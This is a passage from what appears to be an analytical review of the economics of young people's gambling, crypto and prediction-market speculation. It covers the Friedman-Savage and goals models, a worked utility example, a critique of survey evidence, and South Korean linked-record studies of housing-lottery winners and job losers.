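Another reply is that even if machines replace labour, savings might not protect the people who hold them. Property rights depend on courts and soldiers to enforce them. Rome's senators grew rich by turning free farmers into dependent tenants, but in the western empire they eventually lost power to the military men they relied on. Whoever controls the most capable machines could likewise ignore or seize other people's fortunes. The analogy is loose, since the Roman change took centuries and some senatorial families adapted well. But if it holds, it also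 undermines the case for desperate gambling, because the winnings might be worthless by the time the winner needed them.

### Gloom is not the only candidate

Some writers think the gloom is overdone. The Wall Street Journal's *Gen Z Isn't Screwed* accepts that young people face difficulties but denies that theirs are uniquely bad. Fortune (2026) reports an Urban Institute survey in which nearly two-thirds of Gen Z adults thought their generation had it harder than earlier ones, yet 56 per cent expected their own finances to improve within a year. Only pessimism about their own lives, rather than their generation's, gives people a reason to gamble. Money with Katie, a personal finance newsletter, objects from the left that calling a generation nihilistic treats real economic strain as a quirk of young people's minds.

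Jay (2026), in *Financial Nihilism*, agrees that rents are high but attributes young people's speculation to too much comparison of values. In his account, they grew up with Bitcoin and with games that had three or four currencies, each worth whatever the game's owner decided. They came to see all money, including the pound and the dollar, as tokens in somebody's system. This is closer to what Kofinas first meant. It also leads to different predictions. Young people with good incomes should be just as willing to speculate as poorer ones, and cheaper housing would not make them stop.

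Easier access is another explanation for the growth in betting. *The Gamble of Your Life* (Maggiulli, 2026) traces the sports boom to May 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down the federal law that had kept most states from legalizing sports betting. Bets with US sportsbooks rose from $6.6 billion in 2018 to $165 billion in 2025. The share that the sportsbooks kept rose from 6.7 to 10.1 per cent, so customers' yearly losses went from about $0.4 billion to nearly $17 billion. Some of this growth is money that people used to bet illegally, which never appeared in the statistics. Still, slow economic decline can't easily explain a 25-fold rise in the seven years after the law changed.

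Phones matter too. In *For Gen Z, everything looks like an investment. But it isn't*, Jambusaria (2026) points out that Gen Z is the first generation to have a sportsbook, a brokerage account, a crypto exchange and a prediction market on one device. Jambusaria is an executive at LPL Financial, a brokerage with an interest in keeping investing separate from betting. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll has described how slot machines keep people playing, and 404 Media extends her account to trading apps and prediction markets. In *Raised to swipe, ready to bet*, Kennedy (2026) argues that digital rewards in childhood prepare people for betting as adults. Krugman thinks that gambling, including on shares and crypto, has become an epidemic of addiction (*America the Addicted*).

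Arkolakis, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Gambling for Goals*, accept that trading has become easier, cheaper and more like a game. But they argue that access alone can't explain why only some people have taken up risky bets, since it has improved for nearly everyone. This argument doesn't rule out addiction or a love of sport, which also differ from person to person. The paper still goes further than the essayists by specifying who it expects to gamble and why.

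### Friedman and Savage

Their starting point is a 1948 paper by the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage, who wanted to explain why people who buy insurance also buy lottery tickets. Economists usually assume that each extra dollar is worth a little less than the one before. The standard way to write this is to value wealth W at its natural logarithm, ln W. Going from 300 to 200 then lowers satisfaction, which economists call utility, by 0.405, while going from 300 to 400 raises it by only 0.288. Someone who values wealth this way refuses any fair bet, meaning one that neither gains nor loses money on average, and is willing to pay for insurance.

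Friedman and Savage suggested that, over a middle range of wealth, each extra dollar adds more satisfaction than the one before. In their example, an unskilled worker may take a gamble that offers a small chance of rising into the middle class, even though it is more likely to leave the worker among the poorest unskilled workers. Friedman and Savage chose this pattern to fit such behaviour and did not derive it from anything more basic.

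### The goals model

Arkolakis and colleagues derive the bend from an all-or-nothing goal, such as buying a home. In their model, a person starts with some wealth and lives for two periods. The goal costs a fixed sum and adds a fixed amount of utility. Savings earn no interest, and a risky asset pays a high or a low return but breaks even on average. The person decides how much to spend now and whether to save the rest safely or gamble it.

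The result depends on wealth. Poor people give up on the goal and save safely, while rich people save safely and buy it. People in a range between them gamble, and reach the goal only if they win. This explains how the same closed-off future could produce both of Scanlon's groups. Those who seek safety may be just as unhappy about their prospects as those who gamble.

Four predictions follow:

1. Gambling appeals most to people who care about goals that they can't reach by safe saving.
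2. The appetite for gambling rises and then falls with distance from the goal. People close to it don't gamble, and people very far from it either don't gamble or choose long shots with huge payouts.
3. People gamble less once they reach the goal. A setback such as losing a job can start them gambling, especially if they could previously have reached it safely.
4. Gamblers spend more today than savers with the same goal and similar wealth, because they have partly given up on saving.

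Arkolakis and colleagues found support for all four among cryptocurrency users in South Korea.

In the model, people don't gamble if they can scale the goal down. Someone who would be nearly as happy with a smaller flat buys one instead. The result therefore depends on goals being all-or-nothing, or on people treating them that way. A down payment is the obvious example. Arkolakis and colleagues suggest that social standing can also feel all-or-nothing, because people think in categories such as rich and poor. The model also works the same way whether houses became more expensive or ambitions grew. Their paper cites a survey in which Gen Z respondents defined financial success as a net worth of $9.5 million, on average, a goal that is out of reach at almost any house price.

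The fourth prediction also bears on the claim that betting takes money from building. In the model, low saving and gambling both result from a goal that is out of reach. Without the gamble, the poorer gamblers would drop the goal and spend half their wealth at once, more than they spent as gamblers. Only the richer ones would start saving for the goal.

### A worked example

A simpler, one-period version shows the mechanism. Suppose a renter wants a home that requires a down payment of 200 (all sums are in thousands of dollars). Without the home, wealth W gives utility ln W. With it, the renter has W − 200 left and gains one unit of utility, so total utility is ln(W − 200) + 1.

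A renter with 300 is better off keeping the money, which is worth 5.704, than buying the home and having 100 left, which is worth 5.605. Now suppose the renter can bet 100 on a fair coin flip. Losing leaves 200, which is worth 5.298. Winning gives the renter 400, enough to buy the home and have 200 left, which is worth 6.298. The average is 5.798, so taking the bet is better than keeping the money, even though its expected profit is zero.

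The best fair bet in this example always ends at either 200 or 400. The renter could make this bet by buying 200,000 event contracts that pay 1 dollar each, at a price that would leave exactly 200 after a loss.

| Wealth | Value without a bet | Price of each contract | Stake | Value with the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 5.394 | 10 cents | 20 | 5.398 |
| 260 | 5.561 | 30 cents | 60 | 5.598 |
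| 300 | 5.704 | 50 cents | 100 | 5.798 |
| 340 | 5.942 (buys the home) | 70 cents | 140 | 5.998 |
| 380 | 6.193 (buys the home) | 90 cents | 180 | 6.198 |

Poorer renters choose longer odds, as in the full model. The bet helps most in the middle of the range and hardly at all near the ends. No fair bet helps below 200 or above 400, because the curve has its ordinary shape there and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases.

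Without bets, renters would start buying the home at a wealth of about 316, where its benefit offsets its price. Gamblers with less wealth than that all buy contracts for less than 58 cents. If people bet because they can't otherwise have what they want, they should mostly buy the cheaper side. People who buy favourites at 90 cents could already afford what they want.

Real bets aren't fair, so the flip must still be worth taking after the average loss. Suppose a win brings the renter 380 instead of 400, an average loss of 10 per cent of the stake. The flip is then worth 5.746, still better than the 5.704 from not betting. If a win brings 360, the average loss is 20 per cent and the flip is worth 5.687, so the renter should refuse it. The flip stops being worthwhile at an average loss of about 17 per cent. Kalshi's fee on a 50-cent contract is 3.5 per cent of the stake, which wouldn't put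 the renter off.

Even when one bet is too expensive to be worth making, another may still be worthwhile. With the same 20 per cent loss, the renter could stake 50 on a one-in-four chance and end up with 250 if the bet loses or 410 if it wins. The average value is 5.728, which is again better than not betting. High costs can therefore push people towards smaller stakes at longer odds before they stop people betting altogether. Parlays offer bets of this kind, so their poor value doesn't show that the people who buy them have no larger goal.

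### When the gamble is reasonable

This assumes that the renter knows the odds. Suppose the flip that looks even really wins four times in ten. The value of taking it is then 5.698, slightly less than the renter had without it. If it wins only three times in ten, the value is 5.598, and accepting it is equivalent to losing about a tenth of his wealth. His goal is the same in each case, and he may feel just as justified in accepting.

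Scanlon assumes that young adults understand the odds, writing in the essay quoted by Money that they "aren't confused or bamboozled by the risks they're taking". But a bettor can know that most parlays lose and still overestimate the chance of winning a particular one, thinking it is 10 per cent when it is 6.

A goal such as buying a home makes these mistakes more expensive. Arkolakis and colleagues calculate what happens to people who expect crypto to return 40 per cent a year when the true average is 20 per cent. Without a goal, the mistake costs them about 2 per cent of their wealth. For people near the point where they could just afford a home, it costs up to 8 per cent. Some take risks to get a home they are unlikely to get, and others gamble away one they could have bought safely. The calculation is stylized and uses assumed returns, so it illustrates how the two errors combine but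 doesn't estimate actual losses.

Banning a risky asset doesn't necessarily help, because in the same calculation people who lose access to it partly move to another. They are better off if they judge the new one more accurately, but if they are just as hopeful about it, large losses remain. This is a reason to doubt that closing prediction markets would do much to help people with a goal they can't otherwise reach.

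### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out fun and habit. Arkolakis and colleagues accept that both matter, but argue that entertainment mainly explains small bets, and that many of the crypto holders they studied had enough at stake to affect whether they could buy a home. By contrast, the average prediction market trade in October cost about $35 at an average price of 18 cents, so a win would have paid a little under $200, too little for a down payment. Some people bet much more than the average, and small bets add up, but it is hard to see most trades of this size as attempts to change a life.

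The goals model also doesn't explain why people keep gambling after a loss or a win, though it can explain why they start. In the worked example, a renter who falls to 200 stops because no fair bet can help him any more. Krugman instead describes losers who bet again to win back their money and winners who bet again because they won.

The model also doesn't let the renter take a second job, borrow, or move somewhere cheaper, though any of these could be better than a coin flip. It assumes that house prices don't depend on what buyers do. But if thousands of renters won their bets and tried to buy in a town with few houses, prices would rise and some of the winners would still be renting. Because the model follows one person at a time, it can show that gambling makes sense for each renter, but not that it helps renters as a group.

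The model doesn't include a belief that the economy is zero-sum either. The renter only has to think his savings won't be enough. He could believe that the country is getting richer and that most people will do well, and still take the flip.

Arkolakis and colleagues leave prediction markets to future research. The difference between crypto and prediction markets may matter, because crypto holders can hope that the asset will rise for everyone, and many of the Korean survey respondents expected it to. Buyers of event contracts can't make money as a group, so the case for gambling on them depends entirely on how badly buyers want the goal and how well they judge the odds.

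## Surveys: what young investors and bettors say

According to the goals model, people gamble when they want something they can't reach by saving. Pollsters have asked Americans whether that describes them, and many young adults say it does. The share depends on whom the pollster counts and how the question is worded.

### The Northwestern Mutual study

The most widely quoted figures come from Northwestern Mutual's *Americans' Finances are Improving* (2026), a press release about the life insurer's yearly study of attitudes to money. The polling company Harris surveyed 4,375 US adults online between 5 and 21 January 2026 and weighted the answers to match the population. The table gives the percentage of each generation that had put money into a risky asset or was considering it for 2026. Meme stocks are shares that become popular on social media. Gen Z here means adults aged 18 to 29, according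 to Bloomberg's *‘Financial Nihilism’ Pushes Gen Z Toward Prediction Bets, Crypto* (2026).

| Using or considering | Gen Z | Millennials | Gen X | Boomers and older | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports betting or prediction markets | 32% | 24% | 10% | 3% | 17% |
| Crypto | 32% | 35% | 20% | 8% | 24% |
| Options | 17% | 18% | 14% | 4% | 13% |
| Meme stocks | 14% | 13% | 6% | 2% | 9% |

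Nearly 40 per cent of all adults were using or considering at least one such asset, according to PLANADVISER, a trade publication on retirement plans. Of that group, 73 per cent (about 29 per cent of all adults) felt financially behind and believed that risky investments would help them reach their goals "more effectively than traditional methods". Among Gen Z members of the group, the figure was 80 per cent.

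Accounts of the 80 per cent figure often leave out which group it describes. YPulse's *Gen Z is taking more financial risks through meme stocks and crypto* (2026), a post by a youth research company, says that 80 per cent of Gen Z are interested in speculative investments because they feel behind. The figure is 80 per cent of those already interested, including people considering only Bitcoin, as Moneywise's *Millennials and Gen Z are flocking to prediction markets and sports betting* makes clear. InvestmentNews' *‘Financially behind’ young investors turn to prediction markets, sports betting* (2026) gives the 32 per cent as a share of young people who feel behind, but the release gives it for the whole generation.

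Even when reported correctly, the 80 per cent figure can't show that feeling behind leads people to bet, because the release doesn't say how many people with no interest in these assets also feel behind. That share could be large, since only 39 per cent of Gen Z feel financially secure. The statement also joins two ideas, so someone who feels behind, expects crypto to do well and buys football parlays for fun could agree with all of it.

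The same study found that half of Americans felt financially secure, up from 44 per cent a year earlier. The rise was 10 points among millennials and only 3 among Gen Z. Among Gen Z adults who don't own a home, 54 per cent thought they could afford one now or would be able to later, up from 42 per cent. The share who lacked the savings for a down payment fell from 70 to 52 per cent. Owning a home is the standard example of an unreachable goal, yet it seemed to become more attainable in the year when prediction markets grew rapidly.

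Other evidence is less positive. The Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households (SHED)* found that 73 per cent of adults were doing at least okay financially in both 2024 and 2025, down from 78 per cent in 2021. InvestmentNews' *Fed survey reveals cracks beneath stable surface of US financial health* adds that young adults' well-being declined. So many young people are gloomy, but it is unclear whether their number has grown.

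### "Alternative methods" of getting rich

Harris also found that 64 per cent of Gen Z and millennials agreed that "alternative methods" such as crypto, gambling or retail stocks were "the only realistic way to build significant wealth", according to Axios' *Americans pledge trust in prediction markets and sportsbooks* (2026).

That wording is easy to agree with, even for someone who doesn't bet but thinks that a salary alone won't make anyone rich, which is mostly true. The examples also group buying shares with gambling, so a careful investor and a parlay bettor may give the same answer.

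The polling firm Ipsos asked people to pick their top three ways to build wealth. Answers from those aged 18 to 34 were scattered; 18 per cent picked home ownership and 17 per cent picked being an influencer. Almost half of those over 55 picked investing. Separately, 18 per cent of respondents called sports betting and gambling a safe way to build wealth. Many young people seem unsure what works, but these results don't show that they have settled on gambling.

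Harris sells its findings as advice to businesses. In Chief Marketer's *Marketers Must Combat Algorithmic Sameness and Appeal to a Lottery Mindset*, Harris's strategy chief, Libby Rodney, argues that young consumers no longer believe hard work and thrift are rewarded, and recommends that brands run contests to give them a chance to win something. The article reports that 41 per cent of young adults would consider hiring astrologers, witches or similar practitioners to help with life decisions. The Harris Poll's own newsletter says that 4 in 10 young Americans "are consulting witches for major financial decisions". If this is the same finding, the newsletter describes people who would consider hiring such practitioners as already consulting them, and narrows life decisions to financial ones.

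In a poll by the investment platform Betterment, reported by YPulse (2026), 26 per cent of Gen Z respondents called sports betting a deliberate, ongoing part of their financial strategy, compared with 14 per cent of millennials and 1 per cent of baby boomers. More than half of the young investors had bet money they had planned to invest, and 14 per cent did so several times a month. This is direct evidence that betting displaces saving for some people, although the figures don't measure how much money they moved.

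The Daily Signal's *Gen Zers Use Investment Money for Sports Gambling* reports on a survey of 1,000 people who already invest, spread over four generations. The Gen Z figures therefore probably come from a few hundred people at most, none of whom had given up on investing altogether.

Most of these sponsors gain if the public believes that young people have lost faith in ordinary saving. Northwestern Mutual and Betterment sell a more careful alternative to gambling. Coinbase, a crypto exchange, sells one of the risky assets, and Garcia (2025) quotes its vice president of brand, Gareth Kay, as saying that young investors feel "the traditional playbook isn't working". Because companies with opposite products agree, it is less likely that any one of them invented this loss of faith, but all of them have reason to exaggerate it.

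### Polls by bodies with no product to sell

For its 2024 survey, the FINRA Foundation, the educational arm of the body that oversees US brokers, questioned 2,861 people with investments outside their retirement accounts (Lin, Bumcrot and colleagues, *Investors in the United States*, 2025). Of those under 35, 62 per cent felt they needed to take big risks to reach their financial goals, compared with 34 per cent of all investors.

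This supports the loss-of-faith explanation better than the commercial polls do, but the same young investors had become more cautious. The share willing to take substantial risks fell from 24 per cent in 2021 to 15 per cent. Among those who had heard of crypto, the share considering buying it fell from 62 to 49 per cent, and the share who thought it very or extremely risky rose from 42 to 54 per cent. Apparently, people can believe they need to gamble and still not want to. The survey also predates Kalshi's sports contracts.

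YPulse repeats the 62 per cent figure as though it applied to everyone aged 35 and under. Only 26 per cent of adults under 35 hold such investments, so the investors who feel they need to take big risks make up about 16 per cent of the age group. The survey doesn't show how the other 74 per cent, who include many of those with the least to invest, would have answered.

*Most Americans see prediction markets as more like gambling than investing* (American Institute for Boys and Men, 2026) describes a poll of 2,363 adults that Ipsos carried out for the institute, a non-profit group. The poll included an extra sample of 447 men aged 18 to 24. Half of those who used prediction markets said their main reason was entertainment, and 41 per cent said it was making money.

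Only 96 respondents had used a prediction market in the previous six months, so each figure could easily be ten percentage points off. "Making money" is also an answer that a professional trader, a renter trying to win a down payment and a student who wants spending money could all choose. Half of the users named entertainment when it was an option, whereas Northwestern Mutual's published question was only about feeling behind and getting ahead.

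The institute also found that people in states with and without legal online sports betting used prediction markets at about the same rate. The access explanation predicts more use where there is no legal sportsbook. But with so few users in the sample, the poll could have missed a fairly large difference.

### How many people bet

The highest estimate of how many Americans bet is more than ten times the lowest. Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026) reports telephone interviews with a random sample of 2,201 adults in June and July. Navigator Research (2026) and Sacred Heart University (2026) also ran national polls. FiftyPlusOne's *How Americans feel about prediction markets* gives the share of users for each company in the institute's poll.

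| Poll | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sacred Heart University | Bet in the past year | 36.4% |
| Northwestern Mutual | Using or considering sports betting or prediction markets | 17% |
| Navigator Research | Bet on prediction markets "frequently" or "sometimes" | 14% |
| American Institute for Boys and Men | Used Kalshi in the past six months | 3% |
| Gallup | Bet on a non-sports event in a prediction market in the past year | 2% |

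Gallup's 2 per cent leaves out sport, which makes up most trading on Kalshi. Another 7 per cent said they had bet on professional sport, and some of them may have done so through a prediction market. Survey results also depend on what counts as use. A poll for Paradigm, a crypto investment firm, found that 36 per cent of likely voters use prediction markets, but 19 per cent of respondents had only looked at the odds (Bashir, 2026).

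Counting people who are "considering" something also raises totals. Northwestern Mutual's figure for crypto is 24 per cent, but 10 per cent of adults used it in 2025, according to Federal Reserve figures in Digital Watch's *US crypto usage rises to 10% in 2025, Fed reports*. The effect on betting may be smaller, since 14 per cent of adults in the institute's poll had used a betting, fantasy sports or prediction market platform in the previous six months, compared with Northwestern Mutual's 17 per cent.

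YPulse's *Are Young Men Really All in on Prediction Markets?* gives by far the highest figures for young men. It reports that 53 per cent of young adult males had used a sports betting app and that 46 per cent "were addicted to doing it". If both figures refer to all young men, nearly nine in ten of those who had tried an app were addicted, which is hard to believe if "addicted" is meant medically. The institute found that 26 per cent of men aged 18 to 24 had used any betting platform in the past six months. The shorter period explains some of the gap between 26 and 53 per cent, but probably not all of it.

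Gallup, which has asked about gambling for decades, found that the share of adults who had gambled in the past year fell from 64 per cent in 2016 to 44 per cent in 2026, across the same 11 activities. The share who bet on professional sport fell from 10 to 7 per cent, although the money staked with legal sportsbooks grew enormously. Perhaps fewer people now bet far more each. Some may also be reluctant to admit to an interviewer that they bet, and some of the legal money replaced illegal bets.

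Young adults are the age group least likely to buy lottery tickets, the most familiar long shot. Gallup found that 21 per cent of people aged 18 to 34 had bought one in the past year, compared with 39 per cent of those aged 55 and over. The younger group was more likely to bet on sport, at 12 per cent against 4. If young people mainly wanted a tiny chance at a life-changing sum, the lottery would suit them, so this pattern suggests that entertainment and the convenience of apps matter more. But a despairing bettor might prefer sport if he believed that skill gave him an edge.

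### Measuring zero-sum beliefs

Feeling behind is different from believing that other people's gains cause one's losses. Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, measured the second belief among about 20,400 US residents, whom they surveyed online in seven waves between October 2020 and July 2023. They asked people how far they agreed, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with four statements:

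- If one ethnic group gets richer, the country's other groups generally lose out.
- If people without American citizenship do better economically, citizens generally do worse.
- If one country makes more money from international trade, the other generally makes less.
- If one income class becomes wealthier, this usually comes at the expense of the others.

The researchers combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1, where a higher score means stronger zero-sum beliefs. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average that best captures how the answers vary together. The weights were similar, so a simple average gives almost the same results. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.57. The average score was 0.51. Agreement was most common for the statement about income classes.

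Younger people scored higher on zero-sum thinking. They may grow out of it, or they may think this way because they grew up when incomes were rising more slowly. Incomes in the poorer half of the population rose much faster before 1970 than after, and older Americans, who grew up during the faster growth, think in less zero-sum terms. American data alone can't separate the effects of age and year of birth, so the researchers used the World Values Survey, which covers many countries that grew at different times. At any given age, people who saw faster growth in their first 20 years thought in less zero-sum terms, but the effect is small. Growth that was 3 percentage points a year faster goes with a score about 0.01 lower.

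Respondents also rated their household's income against other families' on a five-point scale, and did the same for their parents' and earlier generations' households. Each step up from the parents' position went with a zero-sum score about 0.02 lower, roughly a tenth of the typical spread between people. After adjusting for current income, the difference was 0.04. But people who had dropped below their parents' position weren't significantly more zero-sum. This doesn't fit well with the idea that young adults come to see one person's gain as another's loss because they are doing worse than their parents did.

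Zero-sum belief also varied with where people and their families had lived. Immigrants scored 0.47 on average, compared with 0.52 for people whose families had been in the country for more than three generations. People were less zero-sum if their grandparents grew up in counties that received many immigrants between 1860 and 1920, and more zero-sum if they, their parents or their grandparents grew up where slavery had been widespread. These are correlations, but they suggest that much of the belief predates smartphones and the recent rise in house prices.

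In the survey, zero-sum thinkers were more likely to favour redistribution, affirmative action and tighter limits on immigration. These are all government policies. Someone who thinks the rich got rich at his expense may want the government to tax them, but he won't necessarily bet on parlays too.

### Nobody seems to have asked the same people about both

No survey appears to have measured both zero-sum beliefs and betting in the same people. Chinoy and colleagues asked about politics, family history and fairness, but not gambling. The polls on betting covered money worries and motives and had no questions about whether one group's gains come from another's losses.

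Comparing groups across surveys can't show whether the people who hold zero-sum beliefs are the ones who bet. Young adults hold more zero-sum views and are more interested in betting on sport, which fits the theory. But people with household incomes under $25,000 hold more zero-sum views than richer people, and Gallup found that those with incomes under $50,000 were less likely to gamble than those on $100,000 or more, at 40 per cent against 54. Even the age pattern proves little, because if a third of young adults hold zero-sum beliefs and a third bet, the two groups could be identical or have no one in common.

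Adding the four statements to a poll of people who bet and similar people who don't would be cheap and would show whether betting is correlated with agreeing with them. It wouldn't show which came first, because losses can make people pessimistic, and they may then give that pessimism as their reason for betting. To find out, researchers would have to question people before they opened an account and again later, and check the answers against records of what they did with their money, as the Korean study of crypto users did in part.

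## Linked personal records and natural experiments: what changes the appetite for long shots

Arkolakis and colleagues studied what people do with their money using anonymized records instead of survey answers. The records link the files of South Korea's leading credit bureau, mobile phone company and credit card company, person by person. The credit bureau tracks debts, missed payments and card spending, and estimates income and assets. The phone company, SK Telecom, counts how often each person opens different kinds of app. The sample covers about 1.4 million people between January 2021 and December 2023.

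### What the Korean records measure

The study's main measure of appetite for long shots is how often people open crypto trading apps. Each app counts at most once a day, so someone who opens two exchange apps on each of ten days scores 20 for the month. A heavy user scores at least 30. In July 2021 about 17 per cent of the sample opened a crypto app at least once, and about 7 per cent were heavy users.

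App use doesn't show whether someone is buying or selling crypto. To check the measure, the researchers surveyed 2,301 SK Telecom customers in March 2026. Three-quarters of heavy crypto app users owned crypto, compared with 45 per cent of moderate users and 25 per cent of non-users.

Heavy users owned an average of 22.2 million won of crypto, or about $16,000, but a few large holdings pull that average up. The median heavy user held only about 0.75 million won, roughly $540, while a down payment on a flat around Seoul is about $129,000. Some heavy users have enough at stake to hope for a home. A quarter expected to gain at least $38,000 over five years if things went well. But only 26 per cent thought losing all their crypto would seriously hurt their finances, so for most it was a fairly small bet.

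Heavy users were not the poorest people in the records either. They were mostly men, earned about a fifth more than non-users, and were nearly as likely to own a home (32 per cent against 34). But they had about 15 per cent less in net assets, and more of them were in debt.

### A sure gain or a long shot

The survey included a test of people's taste for risk. Each respondent estimated their own assets and then chose one of four hypothetical offers, shown as sums in won:

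- a certain gain of 5 per cent of their wealth
- a 50 per cent chance of gaining 10 per cent
- a 10 per cent chance of gaining 50 per cent
- a 1 per cent chance of gaining 500 per cent

All four offers are worth the same on average. Choosing any of the last three means taking on risk for no extra reward, and the researchers call people who do this risk-seeking.

Respondents also ranked the most realistic ways to reach their main financial goals. Those who picked high-risk investments were 21 percentage points more likely to be risk-seeking than people with similar ages, incomes, assets and other characteristics (95 per cent confidence interval about 16 to 26). The link is strong, but its direction is unclear, because a person who simply enjoys risk would probably choose the long shot and also call risky investments realistic.

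People who were risk-seeking in the test were 5.6 percentage points more likely to own crypto. Accounting for goals and for how much people expected Bitcoin to rise reduces this gap to 2.4 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. People who thought they needed risky investments were still 9 points more likely to own crypto, give or take 5 or 6. Goals may therefore explain some of what looks like a fixed taste for risk. But the test measures that taste crudely, with a single hypothetical question, and a crudely measured factor tends to look less important than it is when other factors are included. All the factors together account for only about 9 per cent of the variation in who owns crypto.

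The test is also limited in what it can show about betting, because no one can lose money on any of its four offers. Someone who buys an event contract can lose the whole stake, and a person who likes a free chance at a fortune may still refuse to pay for one.

### Too poor to bet, too rich to need to

The goals model predicts that people in the middle of the wealth range gamble most. To test this, Arkolakis and colleagues looked at survey respondents who didn't own a home and rated buying one as extremely important. Crypto ownership was highest among those with 50 to 100 million won in assets (about $36,000 to $71,000) and lower on either side. Share ownership was highest among those with more than 100 million won.

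The poorest respondents were the most likely to name "buying lottery tickets or betting on events" as a realistic route to their goals. This also fits the model, in which people further from a goal want longer odds. It is the study's only direct evidence on event betting, and it shows what people consider realistic, not whether they bet.

The researchers call these patterns suggestive, which seems right. They come from one part of a survey of 2,301 people, and assets are a rough stand-in for how far away a home feels. In the much larger phone and credit records, crypto app use declines somewhat as assets rise, but those records also include people who don't want a home.

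### Winning the right to buy a flat

Comparing people at one moment can't show whether reaching a goal changes them. To test that, the researchers used South Korea's housing lottery, in which some people get a home by luck. Developers sell many new flats before building them, at regulated prices typically about 20 per cent below market value, a discount worth about $114,000. Applicants generally must not own a home, must meet income and asset limits, and must have paid into a special savings account. The system ranks them by family size, savings history and age. If too many applicants tie for the last places, a computer draws the winners at random.

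Because there is no public list of applicants, the researchers looked for households that owned no home before applying, appeared at a new building around its move-in date, and became owners. They kept only projects with more applicants than flats, which left 1,347 likely winners. They compared the change in each winner's app use with the change over the same months among people who would win later. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a crash in the price of Bitcoin. Later winners make a good comparison group because they also wanted a flat enough to apply.

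Ten months after the date when winners could sign their contracts, they were using crypto apps 21 per cent less than in the month before it, a fall of nearly two uses a month. Their chance of being heavy users fell by four percentage points, or 32 per cent. There was no comparable fall in their use of stock-trading apps.

These estimates are less certain than the 21 per cent figure suggests. Averaged over all the months after the win, the fall in app use is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, meaning that a difference this large would turn up by chance almost one time in ten even if winning had no effect. The result for heavy use is significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The inferred list of winners leaves out those who never completed the purchase, perhaps because they couldn't raise the money, and it may include a few people who got their flats in another way.

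Crypto use might fall after a win because winners sell their crypto to raise a down payment and avoid further risk once they have a mortgage, rather than because they have met their goal. Arkolakis and colleagues reply that winners outside the Seoul region also bought homes but didn't cut back on crypto. This is some evidence against that explanation, but homes cost more around Seoul, so winners there probably needed more cash. The steady use of stock apps is better evidence, because people raising cash would probably sell shares too.

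Even at face value, the estimates imply that winners kept about four-fifths of their crypto app use, and that about two-thirds of the heavy use remained. Winners may still have had other goals, and they typically had to wait two or three years to move in. But if wanting a home were the main reason they followed crypto, their use would probably have fallen much more.

### Losing a job

A goal can also move further away, for example when someone loses their job. The researchers took 474,227 people who had a job throughout the first half of 2021 and identified those who became unemployed in the following twelve months. The table shows how much more crypto app use rose among them than among similar people who stayed in work, with standard errors in brackets. An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

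| Group | Any use (percentage points) | Heavy use (percentage points) | Uses per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +1.7 (0.3) | +0.9 (0.2) | +0.21 (0.11) |
| No crypto app use before | +3.0 (0.4) | +1.0 (0.2) | +0.24 (0.06) |
| Earlier crypto app users | +1.5 (0.5) | +0.4 (0.5) | −0.10 (0.29) |

Across the whole group, any use and monthly uses both rose by about 6 per cent. The first estimate is fairly secure, with a plausible range of about 4 to 8 per cent, while the range for the second runs from zero to about 12 per cent. Use of stock apps rose more modestly, and use of most other kinds of app hardly changed, so free time alone doesn't explain the result.

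The model predicts that a setback mainly affects people who weren't gambling before, and the rise in new users fits that. The researchers describe the changes among earlier users as small and insignificant. That is true of how much they used the apps, but according to the study's appendix, they were significantly more likely (by 1.5 points) to keep using them at all.

A weakness in this test is that the credit bureau updates a person's employment status when a new financial record arrives, such as a loan application. The people recorded as newly unemployed may therefore include unusually many who had just dealt with a lender. This matters because people who took out a new unsecured loan increased their crypto use by about 2.4 uses a month, roughly twelve times the increase after a job loss. Some of them may have borrowed to buy crypto. Unemployed people might also open the app to sell coins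 and pay their bills.

In the same records, heavy users borrowed and spent more than other people with similar assets. In the middle of the asset range, 41 per cent of heavy users had unsecured loans, compared with 23 per cent of everyone else, and they spent about a third more each month. Arkolakis and colleagues interpret this as people partly giving up on saving, but they accept that the pattern would look the same if heavy users had always found it hard to control their spending.

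### American renters who give up

A US study with a weaker design finds a similar link between gambling, spending and housing. *Giving Up* (Lee and Yoo, 2025) uses a life-cycle model, fitted to US data, that simulates how households decide over the years how much to spend, work, save and invest, and whether to buy a home. In the model, renters who come to think they will never own a home spend more of what they have, work less hard and take bigger investment risks.

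House prices drive this. *The housing crisis is also a crisis of hopelessness* (Ma, 2025) reports that the median home cost 3.57 times the median household income in 1984 and 5.81 times in 2022. Lee and Yoo project that Americans born in the 1990s will retire with a home ownership rate 9.6 percentage points below that of their parents' generation. By the time they turn 30, 15 per cent of them may have given up on owning a home, according to Moneywise's *What happens when young Americans give up on owning a home?* Both projections come from a simulation, so they depend on how house prices and incomes develop and on whether real renters behave like the simulated ones.

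Lee and Yoo also compared real renters with homeowners of similar net worth:

- **Spending.** Discouraged renters spent about 10 per cent more on credit cards, according to DL News' *Young people are so poor that they're forced to invest in crypto*.
- **Work.** Among people with less than $300,000, 4 to 6 per cent of renters reported low work effort, about twice the share of owners. Above that level the two groups were about the same.
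- **Crypto.** Renters with less than $300,000 were more likely to own it than comparable owners. The gap was widest between $50,000 and $300,000, and people below $50,000 had too little spare cash to invest.

The crypto pattern resembles the Korean one, with the most gambling in the middle of the range. The difference in work effort is small in absolute terms, at two or three extra people in every hundred. Around 95 per cent of the poorer renters didn't report low effort.

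None of these comparisons can show that losing hope of owning a home changed anyone's behaviour, because people aren't randomly assigned to rent or own. Those who dislike saving, enjoy risk or care little about a career are less likely to build up a down payment, so their behaviour may be why they rent. A renter who lost money on crypto may still be renting because of that loss.

Comparing owners and renters with the same net worth creates a further problem. An owner with $100,000 may have nearly all of it tied up in the house, while a renter may have it in the bank. The renter can buy crypto or spend more on a card without having given up on anything. Renters are also younger on average, and younger people buy more crypto.

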